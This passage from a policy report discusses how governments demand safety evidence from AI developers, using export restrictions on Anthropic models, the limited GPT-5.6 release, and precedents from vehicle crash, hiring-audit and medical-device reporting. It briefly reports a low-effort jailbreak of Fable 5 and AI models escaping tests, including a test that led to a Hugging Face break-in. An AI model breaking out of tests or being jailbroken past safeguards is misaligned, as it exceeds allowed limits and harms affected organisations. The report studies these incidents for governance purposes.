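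Officials also did not make clear what had satisfied them, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted at the time. During the talks they reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic did not provide those, and many security experts think nobody can. The government must have accepted a lower standard, but it has not told other companies what it is.

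### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before the launch of GPT-5.6, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the model's release while the administration worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request to an American company before a release.

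On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to around 20 partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had to approve each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government who was participating. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that CAISI then ran more tests, company staff met officials, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 7 July. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later.

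No particular finding seems to have prompted the request. OpenAI had reported that Sol, the most powerful version, stayed below the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. Officials did not publish what level of ability would justify a limited release or what test result would end one. OpenAI agreed to the request as a short-term step and wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

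The restriction also controlled only which customers could use GPT-5.6. It had no effect on OpenAI's own tests, which were a more immediate danger. One of those tests led to the Hugging Face break-in in July.

### Licensing without a licensing law

Conner's October article calls the result a de facto licensing system, an argument Conner had made at length in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. According to the August piece, the government was deciding what standard a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it, without explicit authority from Congress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank well to the right of the Center for American Progress, describes the June executive order in similar terms.

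Kessler's testimony supports them. He told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the voluntary route in the order. A developer that hears this will treat voluntary testing as compulsory, but it gets none of the protections of an ordinary licensing system, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision or a right of appeal.

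Speed is the best argument for letting officials act at their own discretion. A jailbreak can spread online within hours, and an agency that must first publish a rule and invite comments will act too late. Officials may also have secret evidence. They can also reverse a discretionary order quickly, and in this case they reversed it in under three weeks, after obtaining a stronger classifier and promises of earlier access. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

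The strongest argument against discretion is that outsiders cannot tell a sound decision from a vindictive one. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military use of its models and had labelled it a supply chain risk. Officials who spoke to Axios focused on the company's manner, and a source familiar with their thinking suggested that a change of attitude might resolve the dispute. The legal basis is also doubtful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

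Improvised action can also discourage companies from sharing evidence. After Amazon found and reported a flaw in the model, its own engineers lost the chance to use it, and some of them joked that their company had "snitched". The next company to find a flaw in a supplier's model may tell only the supplier.

Conner wants Congress to give the government a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic takes a similar position, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. Such a power would still let the government act almost as quickly. For instance, a law could let an official suspend a model for 14 days if the developer receives the evidence in writing the same day, and allow an extension only if a second agency confirms the danger by testing. Under that rule, the June order would have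 lapsed on the 26th unless testers had found something worse than Amazon did.

### Weighing the two possible errors

A regulator can block a safe model or approve a dangerous one, and reducing one error usually increases the other. A small example shows how to weigh the two errors.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. On average it flags 4 of the 5 dangerous models and 9.5 of the 95 safe ones, or 13.5 in all. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore

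4 / (4 + 9.5) ≈ 30%

A flag raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 30%, which is a strong reason to investigate further. But if the regulator banned every flagged model, about seven in ten of the banned models would be safe. A clean result is reassuring but not conclusive, because one of the 86.5 unflagged models is still dangerous.

Suppose the regulator gives flagged models a second test, which has the same error rates but makes its mistakes for different reasons. It flags 3.2 of the 4 dangerous models and 0.95 of the 9.5 safe ones, so a model that fails both tests has a 77% chance of being dangerous. But the second test also clears 0.8 dangerous models that the first one had caught.

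Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many times worse it is to pass a dangerous model than to block a safe one, a ratio written as *r*. A policy's loss is *r* times the number of dangerous models it passes, plus the number of safe models it blocks. The last column of the table shows the values of *r* for which each policy has the lowest loss.

| Policy | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked | Best policy when *r* is |
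|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 5 | 0 | below 0.3 |
| Ban after two flags | 1.8 | 0.95 | 0.3 to about 11 |
| Ban after one flag | 1 | 9.5 | about 11 to 86 |
| Ban everything | 0 | 95 | above 86 |

If a dangerous model would only embarrass its users, the regulator should wait for the second test. If it could help someone kill thousands of people, *r* may well be above 11, in which case one flag is enough for a ban even though most flagged models are safe.

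However, a regulator rarely has to choose between allowing a model's release and banning it permanently. Blocking a safe model for two weeks does far less harm than banning it for good, so the same danger gives a higher *r* for a pause than for a ban. One flag can therefore justify a short pause while the second test runs, even when it would not justify a ban.

The figure of 5 in 100 is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody knows how many new models are dangerous. If 1 in 100 were dangerous, a flagged model would have a 7% chance of being dangerous. If 20 in 100 were, the chance would be 67%. Two sensible officials with different guesses can read the same test result in opposite ways, so they should state their guesses before they argue about the result.

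In these terms, Amazon's report was a flag. Repeating Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 would have confirmed the jailbreak but shown little about how dangerous it was. A better second test would have been to give the same prompts to models already on sale, then try Fable 5 on harder targets. Testing the other models might have taken an afternoon, and officials could have asked for a pause on new sign-ups in the meantime.

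### Passing the lesson on

A flaw in one company's safeguards may also exist in another's, and the affected model may be in use in countries whose governments don't know about the flaw. The June executive order provides for a federal clearinghouse for information on software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised to join the clearinghouse and to show the government the safeguards it builds after a serious jailbreak, so that officials can test them independently.

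Whoever receives a warning needs to know how serious it is. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners because, it says, governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on ease of use, because it needed little more than a request to fix some code.

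The scale would give officials a common vocabulary, but they would still have to decide which score triggers which response. The first criterion could also mislead them because it compares a jailbroken model with whatever is already available. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every jailbreak will score low while the overall danger keeps growing.

Confidentiality often keeps useful information from reaching other agencies and developers. Some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn from developers' assessments of internal use. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing because those assessments may contain the information that matters most for national security. Federal agencies are better able to act on that information than a state emergency office. Export control letters are also private, so other developers cannot learn from one what the government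 objected to unless someone leaks it.

Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act is the best existing channel for sharing safety evidence between governments. It lets the European Commission and member states exchange information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. With such an agreement, American officials could in principle see what OpenAI and Anthropic told the AI Office about models that escaped from tests. Arnold and Llerena argue that sharing then takes little extra effort, since the company has already produced the information.

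Sharing evidence risks leaks, and developers can fairly object that they will write more cautiously if their answers to one regulator can reach a dozen others. But most recipients need only part of the evidence. Another developer can check its own model if it knows the type of attack and the fix. A foreign government that relies on the model also needs the version number and the test results. Only an institute that will repeat the attack needs the working prompts. The authority should agree with the developer on who will receive what when it first requests the evidence, because a developer has little reason to consent just after a bad result.

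## When demands for evidence have worked and when they have failed

Laws, audits and contract terms all cost money. According to an old argument in economics, they may be unnecessary because good companies will publish their evidence voluntarily and their competitors will then have to follow.

### Why companies might disclose without a law

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981. They assumed that buyers can check a company's claims, so the company gains nothing by lying, and that buyers treat silence as bad news.

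Suppose three developers sell similar models. A buyer who knew how safe each one was would pay $90 for A's model, $60 for B's and $30 for C's. Buyers know these three values but not which model is which, so if no developer publishes its test results, buyers will pay the average, $60. A does better by publishing its results and charging $90. Buyers then know that the other two models are B's and C's, and offer the average of their values, $45. B now gains by publishing too, because $60 is more than $45. That leaves only C, and buyers can work out that its model is worth $30. Economists call this process unravelling.

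Frontier AI has not unravelled like this. Developers' disclosure about risks is still patchy, and at least four of the argument's assumptions fail.

One condition is that proof is cheap. If convincing evidence costs $20 per sale, A still publishes, because it keeps $70 instead of the $60 it would get by staying silent. B stays silent, because it would keep only $40 by publishing and gets $45 otherwise. If the evidence costs $40 per sale, A stays silent too, and buyers learn nothing. Proof about frontier models is expensive, as METR's investigation at OpenAI showed.

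The argument also depends on each company already knowing how good its product is. A developer that has never tested whether its model helps novices make weapons has no result to publish, and buyers can't tell it apart from a developer that has withheld a bad one. A developer that expects a bad result can skip the test.

Buyers may not react to silence either. If half of them still pay $60 for any model they know nothing about, C, the developer with the least safe model, earns an average of $45 by staying silent and $30 by publishing. US federal agencies got access to Grok after xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card. Many of those a model could hurt, such as a hospital hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack, are also not its customers, so they cannot pressure its developer by refusing to buy it.

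Finally, someone who sues a developer may use its internal test results to show that it knew about the danger. The developer's lawyers may therefore prefer fewer tests or vaguer reports.

A law that requires a company to run a test and publish the result can't ensure that anyone reads it, and may increase the company's legal risk. Three American schemes that require evidence about AI already in use have had very different results.

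### Crash reports for driverless cars

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered carmakers and operators to report certain crashes. Its Standing General Order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The table is based on NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

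| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage | Report by the 15th of the next month, with exceptions for some minor damage | No report |

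These triggers leave companies little room for interpretation. A crash is any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The deadline runs from the day a company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified the facts. NHTSA chose a broad, objective definition to limit "subjective judgment calls" by companies, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). California's AI law instead leaves developers to decide whether their models have "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

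A company that reports late or untruthfully faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single late report would take almost 14 years to reach that maximum, and a hundred reports would reach it if each were 50 days late.

NHTSA says the driver-assistance reports have informed numerous investigations. It also publishes the data every month, so outsiders can study it. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) looked for crash patterns in 2,703 records, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) combined the reports with a national sample of ordinary crashes to compare automated systems with human drivers.

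But the order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. If one company's cars crash 40 times in 10 million miles and another's crash 10 times in 1 million, the second company reports fewer crashes but has a crash rate two and a half times as high. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore argues that the reports are useful for noticing incidents but cannot be used to compare safety without further data.

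Differences in how companies record crashes also distort the counts. Some manufacturers receive detailed data from their cars straight after a crash, while others may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data may report more crashes for this reason alone. AI developers that monitor their models closely will have the same problem.

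In its 2025 amendment, NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes, added a damage threshold for minor ones, and stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with no crashes. In 2026 commenters asked it to add near misses, mileage and independent verification. NHTSA declined all three for now. It considered near-miss reports too burdensome. It said it could ask for mileage during an investigation, and that verification would delay the first report.

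In crash reports to NHTSA, companies may claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative of the crash. These can be the most informative items. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025 with driver assistance on. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla redacted all three items in both reports, so NHTSA can read them but other carmakers and car owners cannot.

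NHTSA has also questioned whether Tesla reports crashes on time. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 100 Tesla reports, many filed months after the crashes. The agency asked Tesla to explain the delays and why it had not reported a fatal crash that officials had read about in a newspaper. The letter opened an inquiry and did not find a violation. But it shows that a clear trigger and a large penalty do not guarantee prompt reports, and that a regulator can learn of unreported crashes from the news.

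### The Cruise case

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included the dragging, but technical problems stopped that part from playing. The written report that afternoon also omitted the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct its account in a second report ten days after the crash. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes this sequence.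 NHTSA had requested the video and discovered the omission by watching it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said it learned of the second movement only from another government agency, according to PowerNation's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxis Claiming GM “Misrepresented” The Autonomous Cars’ Safety*. Several authorities then acted.

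| Authority | What it did |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Suspended its permit to carry passengers, and later imposed a $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | Imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| Federal prosecutors | Charged Cruise with providing a false record, then deferred prosecution in return for a $500,000 fine and cooperation |

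The CPUC imposed the maximum penalty of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, or $112,500 in total (Carrier Management, 2024). Cruise had offered $75,000. The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million, a very small sum for a company the size of General Motors.

Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. The company stopped its driverless service nationwide, and by January 2024 its leaders had left and it had laid off about a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune (2024). The DMV said in *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that it suspended the permits because the cars were not safe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Nobody can say how much of the damage to Cruise came from the crash and how much from hiding part of it. Still, any company that runs driverless cars in California now knows that an incomplete report can put its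 permit at risk.

The evidence also led Cruise to recall all 950 of its cars a month after the crash to update their software (Newsday). NHTSA made the company report its mileage, fleet size, software updates and traffic violations, context the agency does not routinely get from anyone else.

Under the amended order, Cruise could have filed its first report on 7 October instead of 3 October. An update would have been due on 15 November, three weeks after California suspended the permits. The slower timetable saves companies work, but in a case like this it would give officials less chance to compare an early account with the video.

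### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

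The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 28/40, or 0.7. American employment lawyers have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 can keep using the tool without breaking that law.

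Very few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may not have used a covered tool. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion, and according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, companies essentially decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer can therefore avoid publishing by concluding that its managers give another factor more weight than the software's score.

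This is how the unravelling argument fails in practice. Job applicants cannot assume that an employer has a low ratio just because it doesn't publish one, since there are too many innocent explanations, and most applicants need the job anyway. An employer that does publish a low ratio may be giving evidence to someone who wants to sue it for discrimination.

City officials did little to close the gap. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller's December 2025 audit of the law's first two years called enforcement "ineffective". City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems. The city had received only two complaints in two years. The auditors also made 12 test calls about the law to the city's helpline, and staff routed 3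 correctly. These figures appear in *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's summary.

Waiting for complaints was a poor way to enforce this law, because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had the most trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees, three years after the city started enforcing the law's audit requirement.

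### Reports about AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans or estimates a patient's risk. A manufacturer must normally tell the FDA within 30 days if it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again, so the requirement covers some near misses. Hospitals have narrower reporting duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

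On paper this is stronger than the state laws on frontier AI, but the reports often leave out what an investigator needs. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) examined 429 reports about devices that use AI. In 108 of them, the problem was potentially related to the AI. Another 148, about a third of the total, contained too little information to tell.

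*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the FDA's reporting system was insufficient for assessing whether they are safe and effective. The FDA designed the system around single events, such as a pump that stops. It works badly when a model becomes slightly less accurate because a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data, since no single patient's case would reveal the decline.

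Even good doctors may not recognise a software failure. If the software overlooks a tumour and the doctor agrees with it, the patient may receive the right diagnosis a year later from someone who never saw the software's answer. Such an error may leave nothing that anyone would think to report, unlike a car crash, which leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report.

Incomplete reports can still be useful. In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 events involving devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of events. Problems with how people used a device were much rarer but about four times as likely to cause harm. A manufacturer that tested only its algorithm would have missed both kinds of problem.

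### What an effective demand needs

The three cases suggest five conditions under which a demand for evidence is likely to change what companies do.

| Condition | Driverless cars | Hiring tools | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger leaves the company little discretion | Mostly met: a physical impact | Not met: employers decide whether the law covers them | Partly met: someone has to suspect the device |
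| False or missing reports bring a penalty | Met, and California can also suspend permits | Weak: small fines and little enforcement | Met in law |
| The recipient can read what arrives | Met for NHTSA, partly met for the public | Not met: applicants get a table of ratios | Partly met: the FDA has experts, but reports lack detail |
| Someone independent can check | Met in serious crashes, through police, video and the news | Partly met: auditors check the tool, but hardly anyone checks who skipped the audit | Weak: much of the evidence stays with the hospital and manufacturer |
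| A decision depends on the answer | Met: investigations, recalls and permits | Not met: a bad ratio has no consequence under the law | Met in law: the FDA can seek a recall |

Three cases cannot prove that these conditions cause success. None had a control group, and cars differ from hiring software in many other ways. The Gujarat pollution experiment is better evidence about independent checks, because it compared similar plants under different rules. No one has shown that the crash order reduced crashes. The claim that it worked is based on the investigations it informed and on what happened to Cruise.

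The evidence is mixed on how much independent verification matters. New York City required an independent auditor for every covered tool and still learned very little. NHTSA requires no outside verification of crash reports, yet officials quickly discovered Cruise's omission, probably because a crash on a city street creates evidence the company doesn't control. An AI developer's internal tests usually create no such evidence, so outside verification matters more for them than the crash reports suggest. The Hugging Face break-in was an exception because the victim had its own records.

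The cases also differ on penalties. Cruise faced modest fines but was badly hurt by losing its driverless permit, while Tesla allegedly filed reports months late despite a possible penalty of $139 million. Companies seem to respond less to the maximum fine than to the chance of being caught and the value of what an official can take away. For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalent to a driverless permit would be permission to release a model or sell it to the government. The European Commission could withdraw permission to release a model, but California's officials could not.

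The medical device example shows that meeting several conditions isn't enough if people cannot recognise the event. The FDA has expertise and legal powers, and manufacturers have a duty to report to it, but it can't act on a failure that looks like an ordinary misdiagnosis. Much of the harm from chatbots is probably also hard to recognise, for instance when someone follows bad financial advice and blames the market.

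### Why recalls may not carry over to general-purpose models

Cruise could fix its cars with a recall because officials knew what had gone wrong, which 950 vehicles were affected and what a safe car should have done. This kind of fix is harder for a general-purpose model. It has no single intended use, so an answer that helps a security engineer may be dangerous if a criminal gets it. A fix can also cause new failures, as when Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked more harmless coding requests. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

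An AI model that runs only on its developer's own computers is easier to withdraw than a car. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours, whereas a carmaker may need months to reach every owner. But thousands of products may depend on a popular model, and a hospital or a bank may have no replacement ready. A regulator planning for a recall should therefore ask who relies on the model and whether an older version is available.

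Evidence of harm is also more scattered for AI than for cars. Pesticides may be a better comparison, because many people handle them and they can hurt people far from the manufacturer. Wei and Heim describe an enormous American network for reporting pesticide harm, which includes farm workers, doctors, medical laboratories, poison control centres and most state governments. A similar network for AI might include banks that detect new kinds of fraud and hospitals that see patients who followed a chatbot's advice. It would collect evidence that no developer has, but somebody would have to connect each report to a particular model.

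### Does the paperwork do more harm than good?

Many companies object that reporting rules take engineers away from safety work, and that small firms can't afford the compliance staff that large ones can. Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers writing about AI in employment, cite New York City's law and new rules in Illinois as signs of growing "compliance complexity".

NHTSA's own cuts to crash reporting are strong evidence that paperwork can be useless. The agency estimated that its earlier crash order took 31,319 hours a year to comply with. By May 2026 it had cut the estimate by 39%, to 19,208 hours. It removed whole categories of paperwork that had taken 5,639 hours a year, including monthly forms from companies with nothing to report. New York City's audits are further evidence, since an employer can pay for one, publish a bad result and change nothing.

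Research on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, supports the point about large firms. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for EU residents. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but the effect persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The GDPR restricts how companies use data as well as requiring documentation, so a rule that only required reporting would probably have a smaller effect.

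The costs of crash reporting are small by comparison. NHTSA estimates that each report takes about two hours and that roughly 110 companies together spend about $2.4 million a year, an average of about 175 hours and $22,000 per company. A frontier developer would need far more than two hours to report a complicated incident, but even a hundred times the average annual cost, or $2.2 million, would be only 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million, the threshold for the heavier duties in the state AI laws. It would be 22% for a start-up with $10 million in revenue. The objection is therefore a good reason to exempt small companies from the heavier duties, but a weak one for exempting large companies.

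Limiting paperwork can also deprive regulators of evidence they need. NHTSA cited the burden on companies when it declined to collect mileage, although crash counts mean little without it. If each of the 67 companies that report crashes of driverless vehicles spent an hour a month reporting its mileage, the total reporting burden would rise by about 4%.

Federal law requires NHTSA to reconsider these choices regularly. The agency needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the reports, and approval usually lasts three years. Before each renewal, it must publish its estimate of the reporting burden and invite comments. Legislators could attach a similar review to AI reporting rules and require the regulator to list the investigations, fixes or refusals that each question has led to. The regulator could then drop questions that have never affected a decision and use the time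 saved to request information it needs.
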